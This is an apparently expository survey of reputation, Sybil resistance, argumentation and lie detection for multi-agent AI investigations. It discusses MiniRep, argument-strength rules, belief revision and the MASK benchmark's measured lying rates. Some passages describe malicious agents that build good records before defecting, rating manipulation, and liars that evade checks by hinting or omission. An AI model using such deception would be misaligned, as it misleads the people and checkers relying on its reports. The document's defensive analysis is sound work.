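The ERC-8004 specification does warn against averaging over all reviewers and leaves users to choose whose ratings to count, but the systems meant to help them choose did not yet exist. Reviewers can attach proof that they paid for the service, but the registry does not verify it. On Base, 92.6% of the ratings with proof attached came from flagged reviewers, the same share as among ratings with no evidence.

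The registry rates whole services, often on qualities such as reachability or response speed, so even an honest score of 100 would be weak evidence that an agent's next claim is true. The findings also apply mainly to open systems. A designer who creates all the agents in an investigation knows how many there are, and needs to worry about Sybils only when agents or ratings come from outside.

### Limiting what extra names can gain

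A system often can't tell which identities belong to the same party, so some designs try to make extra identities useless. EigenTrust does this by sending trust out from a few peers chosen in advance, and two recent proposals for markets in AI services use a similar idea.

*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) rates a provider by tracing payments that connect it to providers the buyer already trusts. In simulated attacks on 813 buyers, manipulating the ratings cost the equivalent of 20% of the buyers' total spending. By the paper's estimate, this is about 23 times harder than manipulating a standard method that recommends whatever similar buyers chose.

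*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) puts a limit on each link of trust between agents. A payment to a stranger goes through only if a path of links with enough unused trust connects the payer to the stranger. If two honest agents each trust an attacker up to $10, honest agents can have at most $20 at risk with the attacker at any time. The attacker can create any number of fake (Sybil) identities that trust one another without limit, but payments to them still have to pass through those two links. In tests with up to 10,000 Sybil identities, the amount at risk stayed within the bound.

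An attacker facing either system would gain more by winning the trust of one more honest party than by creating another thousand identities. Sources that behave well and then defect are therefore still a problem, although AgentValve caps the loss. AgentValve also needs some honest agents to start from. It would be hard to apply to an investigation, because claims have no obvious unit like dollars, so the team would have to decide how much trust each claim uses up.

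### Checking the answer as well as the record

A lie can lower an agent's reputation only after the team has acted on it. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a method for choosing the final answer in multi-agent debate, therefore combines reputation with a check of what the agent is saying now. In the paper's example, seven honest agents correctly give the centre of a circle as (3, −1), while three malicious agents with excellent records say (3, 1). A vote weighted by reputation picks the wrong answer if the three agents' combined weight exceeds that of the other seven.

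Three agents with good records are more likely to outvote seven with mediocre ones when the weights separate those records sharply. With Beta scores as weights, three agents at 0.97 total 2.91, so they outvote the seven only if the seven average less than 0.42. If each error instead halves an agent's weight, three agents with no errors total 3 and outvote seven with two errors each, which total 1.75. Sharper weights make better use of honest experts but also give dishonest agents with good records more power.

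MiniRep handles each question in five steps.

1. It gives each answer a quality score between 0 and 1. The score combines how far the other agents agree with the answer and how likely a small language model, the verifier, thinks it is to be correct.
2. A second small model looks for signs of manipulation, such as a false claim that everybody agrees. MiniRep blocks the answers that look worst on both checks.
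3. It multiplies each agent's weight from its record by e^(3(q − median)), where q is the quality of its answer and the median is taken over all the answers. It cuts the weight further if there are signs of manipulation.
4. It caps the total weight of agents built on the same model.
5. It selects seven of the ten agents, takes a weighted vote, and updates the records.

If an agent's answer is 0.4 below the median quality, step 3 cuts its weight by 70%, regardless of its record. Blocking cuts the weight by a further factor of more than 100,000.

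The cap in step 4 allows m equally weighted copies of a model to count as 1 + 0.15(√m − 1) agents. Three copies count as 1.11 and a hundred as 2.35, so extra copies add little weight. But MiniRep needs a record of which agents are copies, which Zhang and colleagues suggest a registry could supply. That may work inside a company, but in ERC-8004 owners write their agents' registration files, and most registered agents have no valid file that lists a service.

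MiniRep's records also fall faster than they rise. One of them is a running average of recent answer quality. It moves 30% of the way towards the new answer's quality when that answer is worse than the average, but only 8% of the way when it is better. If an agent at 0.90 gives one answer of quality 0.10, its average drops to 0.66, and the agent then needs 19 answers of quality 0.90 to get back to 0.85.

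Zhang and colleagues tested MiniRep on competition mathematics (MATH), programming problems (HumanEval Pro) and labelling the emotions in short texts (GoEmotions). Three of the ten agents were malicious. The researchers combined seven kinds of attack, four mixes of models and four choices of which agents to corrupt, giving 112 attack conditions per dataset. The seven rival methods included a plain majority vote, Beta scores and a version of EigenTrust. The table gives average scores in per cent, with the best rival chosen separately for each column.

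| | Best rival, no attack | MiniRep, no attack | Best rival, attacked | MiniRep, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 59.25 | 66.75 | 54.37 | 61.95 |
| HumanEval Pro | 79.50 | 77.75 | 77.92 | 78.15 |
| GoEmotions, all labels right | 21.50 | 21.75 | 19.59 | 21.16 |
| GoEmotions, partial credit | 36.42 | 34.42 | 34.87 | 33.94 |

MiniRep did clearly better only on MATH, where its lead comes mostly from choosing better answers from the same ten agents, not from resisting attacks. Without attacks, it was 11.5 points ahead of the Beta score, the best rival under attack. Attacks lowered MiniRep's result by 4.80 points and Beta's by 0.88, which reduced the lead to 7.6 points.

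Much of that may come from the verifier. All the reputation methods learned from the verifier's opinion after each question, but only MiniRep could use it before answering. Testing the Beta method with the same early access would show how much the rest of MiniRep's design adds.

The experiments support keeping some kind of record. Under attack, the plain majority vote fell from 59.25% to 43.75% on MATH and from 79.50% to 51.75% on HumanEval Pro. Beta scores, which are far simpler than MiniRep, prevented most of this drop.

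In two of the attacks, the malicious agents behaved well for 30 questions before they started to attack. On HumanEval Pro, with a mix of seven stronger agents and three weaker ones, MiniRep beat the best rival in five of the eight conditions with these attacks, tied in two and lost in one. It won by one to three problems out of 100. The attacks ran for the remaining 70 questions, which left plenty of time for the agents' records to reflect the change in behaviour. An agent that behaved well until a single important question would be a harder test.

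Zhang and colleagues report single estimates without margins of error, so small differences such as the 0.23-point lead on HumanEval Pro mean very little. MiniRep also had an advantage because it could flag at most 30% of the agents as manipulative on each question, which was exactly the share that were malicious.

A larger limitation is that the agents did not debate one another. Zhang and colleagues generated every agent's answer once and stored it, so that each method would select from the same answers. The malicious agents therefore had no chance to talk an honest agent out of a correct answer, which is one of the main dangers in a real debate.

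The quality score also depends partly on agreement. When the verifier can't distinguish between the answers and scores each 0.5, an answer with a support score of 0.9 from the other agents gets a quality score of about 0.65, while one with a support score of 0.1 gets 0.40. The verifier isn't fully independent, because its input includes how many agents gave each answer. So when most agents share an error, MiniRep could mark down an agent that is right and carry the penalty over to that agent's record.

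## Letting reputation decide between conflicting arguments

When arguments conflict in an investigation, each may use claims from several sources, and each source has its own reputation score. A designer therefore needs one rule for turning these scores into a strength for each argument, and another for what happens when a weak argument attacks a strong one.

### Recording who supplied each premise

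Tang, Cai and colleagues (2011), in *Using argumentation to reason about trust and belief*, link every premise of an argument, and every rule that leads from premises to a conclusion, to the agent that supplied it. In argument P, for example, agent 1 supplies the premise that errors began after the update. P also needs a rule, perhaps that if errors begin straight after an update, the update caused them. If that rule comes from someone else, such as the engineer who wrote the team's manual, P depends on that person as well.

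In their worked example, John is deciding whether to watch a Spanish independent film directed by Pedro Almodóvar. Dave says that independent films by Almodóvar are worth watching, and Jane says that Spanish independent films are not. John has rated neither, but he trusts Mary at 0.9, and she trusts Dave at 0.8 and Jane at 0.7. John's trust in each is the lowest value along the chain, which is 0.8 for Dave and 0.7 for Jane. He believes each rule as much as he trusts the person who supplied it, and he is certain of the facts about the film. The argument for watching therefore has strength 0.8 and the argument against has strength 0.7, so John watches the film.

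If Mary later lowers her trust in Dave to 0.6, the links show which argument to recalculate, and Jane's argument then wins. As future work, Tang and colleagues also suggest a "trust budget" that limits the total distrust an agent will tolerate among the sources of one argument. By varying the budget, the agent could find how trusting it must be to reach a particular conclusion. An auditor could use this to find conclusions that depend on someone the team hardly trusts.

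### The weakest source and its alternatives

John's calculation makes an argument as strong as its least trusted source. In *Argumentation-based reasoning in agents with varying degrees of trust*, Parsons, Tang and colleagues (2011) proved that taking the minimum can ensure that arguments from less trusted sources never overrule arguments from more trusted ones, but multiplying the trust values does not. Suppose one argument needs a single claim from a source at 0.7, and a conflicting argument needs two claims from different sources at 0.8. Multiplication gives the second argument 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so it loses to the argument from the less trusted source.

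This doesn't clearly count against multiplication. If the scores are chances of being right and the sources err independently, 0.64 is the chance that both premises are true, and the argument with one premise is safer. Taking the minimum can be badly misleading for long arguments. An argument with ten premises from ten sources, each scored 0.9, gets a strength of 0.9, although the chance that all ten premises are true is only 0.35.

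The minimum comes from possibility theory, in which a number measures how unsurprising a statement would be, not how probable it is. A Beta score estimates a probability, so a designer who uses Beta scores has better reason to multiply. But the minimum offers some protection against bad sources. Parsons and colleagues show that if an agent is certain of its own information, sources below a chosen threshold can't change the status of any argument above it.

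When an agent doubts some of its own information, the guarantee that the more trusted source wins needs a further condition. Suppose a checker combines a claim from a source it trusts at 0.9 with an observation of its own that it believes only to degree 0.5. The resulting argument has strength 0.5 and loses to one from a source trusted at 0.6. Parsons and colleagues prevent this by scaling down everything the checker hears until none of it exceeds the checker's own weakest belief. The 0.9 becomes 0.45 and the 0.6 becomes 0.30, so the more trusted source wins again. But the checker then ranks its own observations above everyone else's reports, which would be a mistake if its clock was the slow one.

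Numerical scores also rank every pair of sources, even when there is no good basis for comparing them. *An informant-based approach to argument strength in Defeasible Logic Programming* extends Defeasible Logic Programming, a system for drawing tentative conclusions from rules that may have exceptions, and lets each agent leave some pairs unranked. In the comparison method it uses for its examples, argument A is stronger than argument B if at least one of A's sources is more credible than one of B's, and none of B's sources is more credible than any of A's.

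With this method, an argument that depends on a bad source can survive because it also has a good one. In the paper's running example, an argument needs a rule from one source and premises from two others. Other arguments discredit the source of one premise, but the argument survives because the rule's source alone outranks the opposing sources. It fails only if the rule's source is discredited too. This is hard to defend, because the conclusion doesn't follow without the premise. A designer who adopts this system should at least remove premises whose only source has been discredited.

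### Deleting or reversing attacks from weaker arguments

Suppose agents 1, 2 and 3 in the update example have reputations of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.55, and each argument depends only on its own agent's report. P, Q and R then have strengths of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.55. Without reputation, R defeated Q and the grounded set was {P, R}.

A common way to use strengths is to delete every attack by a weaker argument on a stronger one. This removes the attacks on Q by P and R, leaving only Q's attack on P. Nothing now attacks Q or R, so the grounded set is {Q, R}.

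The operators would therefore accept Q while also accepting that the time it rests on is unreliable. The errors might still have begun before the update, but the team's only reason for thinking so is a time it has agreed not to rely on. This is a known defect of deletion, which removes the conflict between Q and R from the calculation without resolving it.

Deletion does no such harm when two arguments attack each other, as P and Q do, because the stronger argument's attack stays in place. It causes trouble when the only attack between two arguments comes from the weaker one. The repair proposed by Amgoud and Vesic is to reverse such an attack. R's attack on Q becomes an attack by Q on R, and the calculation now gives

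F(∅) = {Q}, F({Q}) = {Q}.

The team now accepts only Q, so the accepted set no longer contains a conflict. But the team has also rejected R, the report that the clock was wrong, although agent 2 said nothing about its clock. Reversal ensures that the accepted arguments don't conflict, and the reputations alone determine which of the two conflicting arguments the team rejects.

Under both methods, a small difference in score can also reverse the verdict. If agent 3's reputation rose to 0.89, Q would still defeat R. At 0.90, R would no longer be weaker than Q, so its attack would succeed and the grounded set would again be {P, R}. Few agents have long enough records for anyone to distinguish a reputation of 0.89 from one of 0.90.

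### A poor source may be right about the clock

Rejecting R may be a mistake, because agent 3 may be right about the clock whatever its record. Agent 2's record may also be irrelevant. If the agent earned its score of 0.9 while its clock was working, the score reflects how carefully it reads logs and is little evidence of whether the clock has since gone wrong.

ASPIC+, a widely used framework for building arguments out of premises and rules, allows for this by distinguishing kinds of attack. An argument can contradict another's conclusion, as P contradicts Q's. It can instead give a reason why a step in the other argument doesn't work in this case, which is called an undercutting attack. R is of this kind if we read Q as moving from "the log shows errors before the update" to "errors began before the update". R leaves open when the errors began and denies only that this log can settle it.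 In ASPIC+, strength can cancel an attack on a conclusion, but an undercutting attack succeeds however weak the attacker is. (Tang and Parsons use "undercut" more broadly, for contradicting a premise as well, and let strength decide those attacks.)

With undercutting attacks exempt, R defeats Q and P survives, just as when reputation played no part.

| Treatment of attacks from weaker arguments | Attacks that count | Accepted |
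|---|---|---|
| Keep them all | P and Q on each other, R on Q | P, R |
| Delete them | Q on P | Q, R |
| Reverse them | Q on P, Q on R | Q |
| Delete them, except undercutting attacks | Q on P, R on Q | P, R |

The exemption is justified because Q's strength is no evidence about the clock. But it also gives bad sources a lot of power, since an agent that is wrong nearly half the time can defeat the best-supported argument in the investigation by saying that a clock was slow. Someone can attack R in turn, but only with an argument about the clock or about agent 3.

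Suppose one clock in twenty is wrong, and agent 3 judges right and wrong clocks alike with 55% accuracy. If agent 3 reports that agent 2's clock is wrong, the probability that it is wrong rises from 5% to only 6%. The same report from a source with 90% accuracy would raise it to 32%. So reputation matters for undercutting attacks too, and with these numbers ASPIC+'s rule treats a 6% possibility as established.

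Still, agent 3 might be much better at judging clocks than at other things, and a general score of 0.55 would hide this. The team could also compare agent 2's clock with an accurate one, which takes a minute and could reverse the conclusion. It would therefore be better for the system to flag R for checking than to use any line of the table to decide what happens to the update.

### Adding up independent reports

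The minimum and the product apply to premises that an argument needs together. When several sources support the same premise, the designer has to decide how much each extra source adds. Parsons and colleagues face a similar choice when an agent learns about a source through two chains of acquaintances. They consider adding the two trust values, averaging them or taking the larger. Only taking the larger avoids two problems that letters of recommendation illustrate. Averaging can let a second good letter hurt a student, and adding can let a pile of letters calling a student mediocre beat two that say she is very good.

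The example of the letters doesn't carry over to witnesses. A hundred letters that call a student mediocre are good evidence that she is mediocre. But if a hundred independent witnesses, each right 60% of the time, nearly all say that the errors began after the update, they are very probably right. Taking the maximum on each side would still favor a single opposing witness rated 0.9.

For independent answers to a yes-or-no question, probability theory supplies the right weights. Suppose that before anyone reports, the errors are equally likely to have begun before or after the update. A report of "before" from a source with accuracy p multiplies the odds of "before" by p/(1 − p). Further independent reports multiply the odds again, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Each source therefore gets the weight

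log(p/(1 − p)).

With natural logarithms, a source with accuracy 0.9 has a weight of 2.20 and one with accuracy 0.6 has a weight of 0.41. A source that guesses at random between two answers has accuracy 0.5 and a weight of zero. If agent 2, with accuracy 0.9, says "before" and agent 1 and four others, each with accuracy 0.6, say "after", agent 2 narrowly wins by 2.20 to 2.03. A sixth agent saying "after" with accuracy 0.6 would reverse the result. Adding up the accuracies instead would give the five 3.0 against agent 2's 0.9, which greatly overstates what they know.

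Agent 2's win is very weak evidence for "before". The odds in its favour are 9 × (0.4/0.6)^5 = 1.19, a probability of 54%, which is too low for the operators to do anything drastic. The result is sensitive to errors in the scores. A source with a Beta score has weight log((r + 1)/(s + 1)), where r and s are its numbers of correct and incorrect claims. Eight correct claims and no errors give a score of exactly 0.9 and the weight of 2.20. One error added to that record would reduce the weight to 1.50, and the five would win.

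The calculation changes much more if the five agents aren't independent. Suppose agent 1 read a log and the other four repeated what it said. Their agreement adds no evidence, because they would have said the same thing if agent 1 had misread the log. To avoid double counting, the five reports should count once, with a weight of 0.41, which raises the probability of "before" from 54% to 86%.

Reputation scores can't reveal this, since each of the four may have earned its 0.6 honestly. The designer needs to know where each report came from and who passed it on. When agents only partly depend on one another, for example because they read different logs but run on the same language model, their combined weight should fall between 0.41 and 2.03. The exact value depends on how often they make the same mistakes, which someone would have to measure.

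### Arguing about a source's reputation

So far the scores have been fixed inputs, but agents may have reasons to dispute them. *An informant-based approach to argument strength in Defeasible Logic Programming* lets an agent build arguments for and against relying on a source. In its introductory example, an agent is considering a used phone that a credible source recommends. A second source says that the first is an expert on electronics, and a third says that the first shouldn't be trusted about things it owns. The buyer finds the third source more credible than the second, so it accepts the warning and disregards the recommendation.

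An argument against a source needs no minimum strength to defeat an argument that relies on that source, much as with undercutting attacks in ASPIC+. Only a separate argument in the source's favour can counter the attack, and the more credible of the two prevails. An agent also cannot use a source's own statements to support or discredit that source. For example, if someone who gives medical advice admits to not being a physician, an argument that used the admission to discredit him would undermine its own premise.

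One drawback is that these arguments discredit everything the source says. A slow clock is a reason to ignore the times in agent 2's log, but not the error messages.

In *Arguing about social evaluations*, Pinyol and Sabater-Mir (2013) developed a way for two agents to argue about a reputation report before the recipient uses it. In many systems, the sender attaches its own estimate of the report's reliability, but this helps little if the sender is lying or judges sources differently from the recipient. Suppose one agent says that John is a very good driver because Emma, a good informant, said so. If the recipient thinks Emma is a very bad informant, it has a reason to reject the report without assuming that the sender is lying.

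The sender first gives its conclusion and the evaluations that support it. The recipient can attack any of these evaluations with an argument for a different rating of the same agent in the same role. The two take turns until one has no reply. Ratings run from "very bad" to "very good" in five steps, and the strength of an attack is the number of steps between the two ratings, so "good" against "very good" has strength 1.

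A recipient can tolerate some disagreement by setting an "inconsistency budget", which lets it ignore attacks whose strengths add up to no more than the budget. In one example, the recipient wins the exchange with a final attack of strength 1. It rejects the report if its budget is 0, but with a budget of 1 it can ignore that attack and accept the report. An accepted report then goes to the recipient's ordinary reputation model, which may still give it a low weight.

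Pinyol and Sabater-Mir tested the method in a simulated market with 40 sellers and 20 buyers. A quarter of the sellers offered good quality and a quarter delivered quickly. Some buyers cared only about quality and the others only about delivery, but at first they all told one another only how good a seller was. In most runs they spent 20 rounds trading and exchanging messages. Some of them could buy from only a fifth of the sellers and had to learn about the rest from messages.

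The experimenters then added a new buyer that cared about quality. It gained some experience with a fifth of the sellers and had to judge the other 32 from what the 20 buyers told it. In one condition, it passed every message to its reputation model, which could already discount informants that had proved wrong. In the other, it argued with the sender first and passed on only the reports that survived, with the inconsistency budget set to 0. The experimenters measured accuracy by how close the new buyer's ratings came to the correct ones.

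| Buyers who cared about quality | Share of buyers with restricted trading for which arguing consistently helped |
|---|---|
| 80% | 40–80% |
| 50% | 35–70% |
| 20% | 5–70% |

Within these ranges, arguing made the new buyer significantly more accurate (p ≤ 0.01, with 20 runs per setting). It helped over the widest range when few buyers shared the new buyer's goal, because there were more misleading reports to filter out. Agents had little evidence to argue from when there was too little first-hand experience in the market, and few claims to dispute when there was a great deal, because the protocol doesn't let anyone dispute a direct experience.

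That restriction is a weakness when sources lie. An agent could invent three bad experiences with a rival, and the recipient would have no way to challenge them. The simulated buyers misled one another only because they had different goals, so the experiment provides little evidence about deliberate deception. Pinyol and Sabater-Mir describe the experiment as a proof of concept, and they assume that exchanging messages is a negligible burden compared with a bad purchase.

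Much of the benefit might also have come without argument, if the buyers had reported quality and delivery separately and the new buyer had ignored the delivery ratings. The experiment's only alternative to arguing was passing on every message, so it can't show how much arguing adds beyond what separate ratings would achieve. In an investigation, it would be sensible to start by asking agents what they are rating, such as how accurately agent 3 reads clocks or how quickly it answers.

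### Is this an appeal to authority?

One objection to all these methods is that they judge a claim by who made it. Agent 2's reputation doesn't affect whether the errors began before the update. Textbooks on reasoning warn against accepting a conclusion because an authority endorses it or rejecting one because its author has a bad reputation.

But the operators haven't seen the errors begin. They only have agent 2's report, and if they set aside everything they know about agent 2, they have no reason to believe it. A premise taken on testimony gets its support from the reliability of its source. Ignoring reputation would mean either rejecting all testimony, and losing most of what the other agents have found out, or believing every source equally, which is also a judgement about the sources and usually a worse one.

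This reply seems right about premises, but it doesn't apply to reasoning that the operators can check themselves. Suppose agent 3 points out that agent 2's log records a reply four minutes before the request that prompted it. Anyone with the log can see that something is wrong with the times, so agent 3's score of 0.55 doesn't matter. A system that still deleted or reversed the attack because of that score would make the mistake the textbooks describe.

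Attaching trust to rules as well as premises, as Tang and colleagues do, therefore needs some care. John has to take Jane's word about Spanish independent films until he has watched a few. But the rule that an update causes any errors that follow it is a piece of reasoning, and the operators can see that it is weak whether it came from a trainee or the company's best engineer.

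## Checking a claim against beliefs, and telling mistakes from lies

A belief check, unlike a reputation score, works even on a source's first claim and can catch an error by a source with an excellent record.

### What to compare a claim with

Suppose the operators installed the update at 09:00, and agent 2 reports that the errors began at 08:50. The checker can start by comparing this report with its own observations. If its log shows the first error at 09:31, agent 2 is probably wrong, unless the two logs come from different machines.

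The checker can then compare agent 2's claim with claims the team has already accepted, such as agent 1's report that the service was still working at 09:05. A conflict here is weaker evidence against agent 2, because agent 1's report is also testimony and may be the false one.

Agent 2's own earlier statements are easy to check and sometimes the most useful. Suppose it had said that the update went in at 08:20. The errors, which it timed at 08:50, would then have begun half an hour after the update by its own clock. The 08:50 time looked like an objection to argument P, but the two times together support P. They also suggest a slow clock rather than a lie, since an agent trying to clear the update of blame would be unlikely to say that it came before the errors.

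After these comparisons, the checker can accept the claim, reject it, or accept it and give up an earlier belief. Finding no conflict is a poor reason to accept a claim, because a checker that has no beliefs about disks will find no conflict with any claim about them.

When a claim conflicts with the checker's belief, the outcome should depend on how sure the checker was. Suppose it was 95% sure that the errors began after the update, which is odds of 19 to 1. A report of "before" from a source with accuracy 0.9 divides those odds by 9, leaving about 2 to 1, or 68%. The checker should keep its belief but hold it much less firmly. A second independent and equally accurate report of "before" would reduce the probability to 19%, and the checker should then change its mind.

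### Making room for a new claim

If the checker accepts a claim that contradicts its beliefs, it has to give up some of them. The theory of *belief revision* sets out rules for doing this. Its standard version, AGM, is named after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, who published it in 1985.

Suppose the checker believes that agent 2's clock is right, that agent 2's log puts the first error at 08:50, and that if both of these hold, the errors began before the update. The checker then learns from an accurate clock that they began after it. The usual procedure is to remove just enough old beliefs that the rest no longer imply the opposite of the new claim, and then add the new claim. Dropping any one of the three would be enough. Logic alone gives no reason to choose the belief about the clock, so the checker must also judge which of its beliefs is the least secure.

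AGM revision must always accept the new claim, a requirement called Success. This is reasonable for a reading from an accurate clock but not for a report from agent 2. In *Argumentative Credibility-based Revision in Multi-Agent Systems*, Tamargo, García and colleagues therefore use arguments to decide which parts of a message the checker accepts.

1. For each claim in the message, the checker builds all the arguments for and against it, with its old beliefs and the whole message as premises.
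2. It ranks each argument by its least credible source, and ignores a counter-argument that ranks below the argument it attacks.
3. It subtracts the number of surviving arguments against the claim from the number of surviving arguments for it.
4. A cautious checker accepts the claim if the result is above zero, and a permissive one also accepts it at zero.
5. The checker revises its old beliefs to fit the claims it has accepted.

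In their example, Anna wants to go to Hawaii. The company's client has told her that there is no work to do, and her colleague Paul has said that he can do her work. Her boss now tells her that there is work and that Paul can't replace her if he is ill, and Paul tells her that he is ill. Anna considers the client the most credible, then her boss, then Paul. She rejects the claim that there is work, because she finds the client more credible than her boss. She accepts that Paul can't replace her if he is ill, because the only argument against it depends on Paul.

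The claim that Paul is ill ends in a tie, because the argument against it uses his own earlier statement that he could do the work. If Anna is cautious, she ignores his illness and still believes that he will fill in for her. This result is strange because Paul hasn't contradicted himself; he was available and then fell ill. The method ignores when a source said something, so a designer who compares a source's statements should first check whether the situation changed between them.

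Tamargo and colleagues report that their method outperforms a simpler baseline, which rejects a claim only if every source in some argument against it is more credible than the claim's own source. Their evidence is one constructed case, retold here with a server. Agent 3, the least credible source, had said that the log was still growing and that a full disk would stop it growing. Agent 2, which is more credible, had said that the backup worked. Agent 3 now says that the disk is full and that a full disk makes the backup fail.

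There are two arguments against a full disk, one from the growing log and one from the working backup. Both use something agent 3 said, so the baseline accepts that the disk is full and has to give up agent 2's report about the backup. The new method finds two arguments against a full disk and none for it, so it rejects that claim and keeps agent 2's report. This shows that the baseline can give up the belief with the best source. But Tamargo and colleagues ran no experiment on how often either method ends up with true beliefs, and the disk may be full. Their credibility ranking also stays fixed, so agent 3 could contradict itself repeatedly without losing credibility.

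### Why a lie casts wider doubt than a mistake

After rejecting agent 2's report, the team must still decide whether to believe agent 2 about other things. According to Amgoud and Demolombe, an argument against a source's sincerity must show that the source said something it did not believe, and an argument against its competence must show that the source believed something false.

In their system, one lie about taxes is a reason to doubt the source's sincerity about the weather, and one false belief about taxes is a reason to doubt its competence about the weather. The second inference is much harder to defend, because a slow clock affects only the times that agent 2 reports. It would be better to limit doubts about competence to claims that depend on the same instrument or the same knowledge.

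A lie justifies wider doubt because it shows that the source will say things it doesn't believe when it has a reason to, and the checker rarely knows the source's reasons. Suppose honest agents are right 95% of the time, and one agent in twenty is a liar whose claims are true only half the time. The checker should then give a claim from an unknown agent about a 93% chance of being true. Once it has caught the agent lying, it should lower that to 50% on every subject. If the checker discovers the motive, it can limit its doubt to the claims that the motive affects.

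A source can also mislead by saying nothing. Amgoud and Demolombe give the example of a guard whose job is to tell the residents of a building when the elevator fails. To conclude from his silence that the elevator works, the residents must trust him both to notice a failure and to report it. Amgoud and Demolombe treat these as separate kinds of trust, in the guard's vigilance and in his cooperativity. An investigating agent that finds a full disk and doesn't mention it has failed in cooperativity, and checking its statements won't reveal the omission.

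*An argumentation-based approach for reasoning about trust in information sources* describes a doctor who passes on a diagnosis made by a sincere and competent assistant. The patient can believe the diagnosis without assuming that the doctor believes it. A lead agent that forwards a subagent's finding is in the doctor's position, so if the finding is false, the team should check the subagent before accusing the lead agent of lying.

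### Honest sources that speak beyond their expertise

Singleton and Booth (2022) assume in *Who's the Expert?* that every source is honest and experts are always right, so a false report can only come from a source that has spoken beyond its expertise. The checker doesn't know in advance who is an expert on what, and has to work this out together with the facts.

In their example, a reliable blood test shows that patient 1 has condition X. Dr A says that patient 2 also has X, and Dr B says that patient 2 does not. The checker knows only that they can't both be experts on X. It then learns that Dr A had earlier said that patient 1 did not have X. The test refutes this, so Dr A is not an expert on X. If the checker assumes that sources are experts until it learns otherwise, it will trust Dr B and conclude that patient 2 does not have X. The checker knows that Dr A is not an expert but only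 believes that Dr B is one, since a later test could refute Dr B too.

A source is an expert on a statement if it can distinguish every situation in which the statement is true from every situation in which it is false. Dr A, for example, can diagnose condition Y but not condition X, so he can't distinguish a patient who has both from one who has only Y. If patient 1 has both, Dr A can honestly say that the patient does not have X, because as far as he can tell the patient has only Y.

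A single report often covers several subjects. Suppose agent 2 says that the errors began before the update and that the database failed first, and an accurate clock refutes the claim about the errors. One of Singleton and Booth's methods trusts each source on as many basic facts as possible, and it would keep the claim about the database. Another maximises the number of situations that a source can distinguish, and it would not keep that claim. Both methods satisfy all of Singleton and Booth's basic requirements. The first seems better for agent 2, because a slow clock doesn't affect which component failed first.

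A third method treats a source's reports as evidence of its expertise, assuming that sources tend to speak about what they know. If two sources disagree about one case, the method can side with the one that has also made claims on the same subject about another case, where nobody contradicted it. This may work among people who are careful about what they say, but a language model can produce claims on any subject, and it would gain trust by making more of them.

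The model also takes one proven error about X to show that a source lacks expertise on X in every case, so it can't distinguish a source that is right 98 times out of 100 from one that is always wrong. Singleton and Booth acknowledge that fixed expertise is a simplification and that it would be natural for expertise to change over time. For example, Agent 2's clock may have been accurate until last week.

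### Detecting a lie from what an agent must know

A checker needs to know what agent 2 believes before calling it a liar. *Formulating Manipulable Argumentation with Intra-/Inter-Agent Preferences* (Arisaka, Hagiwara and Ito, 2019) starts from facts that the speaker must know. It illustrates its rule with the last round of the party game Mafia, in which a killer, a detective and a civilian remain. The detective knows everybody's role, and the civilian knows only his own. The killer claims to be the detective and says the real detective is the killer. The detective can check this claim in four steps.

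1. She takes two collections of arguments. One contains everything that the players have announced, and the other is her model of what the killer has in mind. In both, arguments that she knows the killer knows to be true take priority over any that conflict with them.
2. She works out which arguments are acceptable together in each collection.
3. She keeps only the arguments that the killer has just announced.
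4. She compares the two results.

The killer's two claims are acceptable together among the public arguments. Neither is acceptable in the detective's model of the killer's mind, because both conflict with the killer's knowledge that he is the killer. The two results have nothing in common, so the verdict is "dishonest". The verdict is "honest" only if the results match exactly and the speaker has announced only things that the checker knows the speaker knows to be true. In all other cases the rule returns "?", meaning no verdict.

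| The killer announces | Checker | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "I am the detective, and she is the killer" | Detective | Dishonest |
| "I am the killer" | Detective | Honest |
| "I am the killer" | Civilian | ? |
| A vague suggestion that she might be bluffing | Detective | ? |

The check gives no verdict on the civilian because he doesn't know the killer's role. It also gives none on sincere guesses, since the speaker doesn't know them to be true. It misses the vague suggestion because the killer can't be certain that there is a detective in the game, so the suggestion contradicts nothing he knows. A careful liar can therefore avoid detection by only hinting.

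An older method classifies a speaker as deceptive when the speaker's announced arguments conflict. Arisaka and colleagues show that this method would wrongly flag a civilian who guesses that one player is the killer and changes his mind after hearing more. It would also miss the killer, whose two lies are consistent with each other.

Each agent keeps a numerical trust value for every other agent. A verdict of "dishonest" can't raise this value, a verdict of "honest" can't lower it, and "?" leaves it unchanged. The rule doesn't specify the size of the change and even allows it to be zero, so a designer has to choose one. Agents use these values to settle conflicts that known facts can't resolve. For example, a civilian who trusts the killer more than the detective will accept the killer's story. The verdicts don't depend on trust, so a bad reputation can't cause a verdict of "dishonest" that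 would lower it further.

In the update example, the rule could identify agent 2 as lying only if the checker knew that agent 2 had seen the errors begin after the update. Having this knowledge is more realistic for software agents than for people, because a designer can record every file an agent opens. But the record contains only the text the agent received, and the agent may have misread it. If the checker assumes too much about what agent 2 knows, an honest mistake will look like a lie. Arisaka and colleagues report no experiments, so it is unclear how often this would happen.

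### Asking a language model the same question twice

With a language model, the checker can also remove the reason to lie and ask for the same information again. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) does this with 1,500 examples. In each example, one prompt gives the model a reason to make a false statement, such as having to write a misleading press statement. The model also answers neutral prompts about the same fact three times, plus two indirect questions if the question is yes-or-no. A second language model records which version of the fact each answer asserts, and a program compares these records.

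If a model's neutral answers are consistent, Ren and colleagues treat them as its belief and count a contradictory statement under pressure as a lie. They don't count evasive answers or cases where the neutral answers are inconsistent. Among the models they tested, Grok 2 lied in 63.0% of the examples, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. These models date from early 2025 or before, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

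Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but also to lie more (a rank correlation of −0.60 with honesty). An agent can therefore earn an excellent reputation on routine questions and still say something false when its instructions give it a reason to. Telling models to be honest helped only partly, raising the honesty score by 12.2% for one small Llama 2 model and 8.8% for another.

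*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the benchmark's six kinds of pressure. In the kind closest to an investigation, the model's instructions contain private facts and encourage it to tell the user something else. These examples need no neutral question because the facts are already in the prompt. Similarly, a designer who knows which log agent 2 had in its context can compare the agent's report directly with that log.

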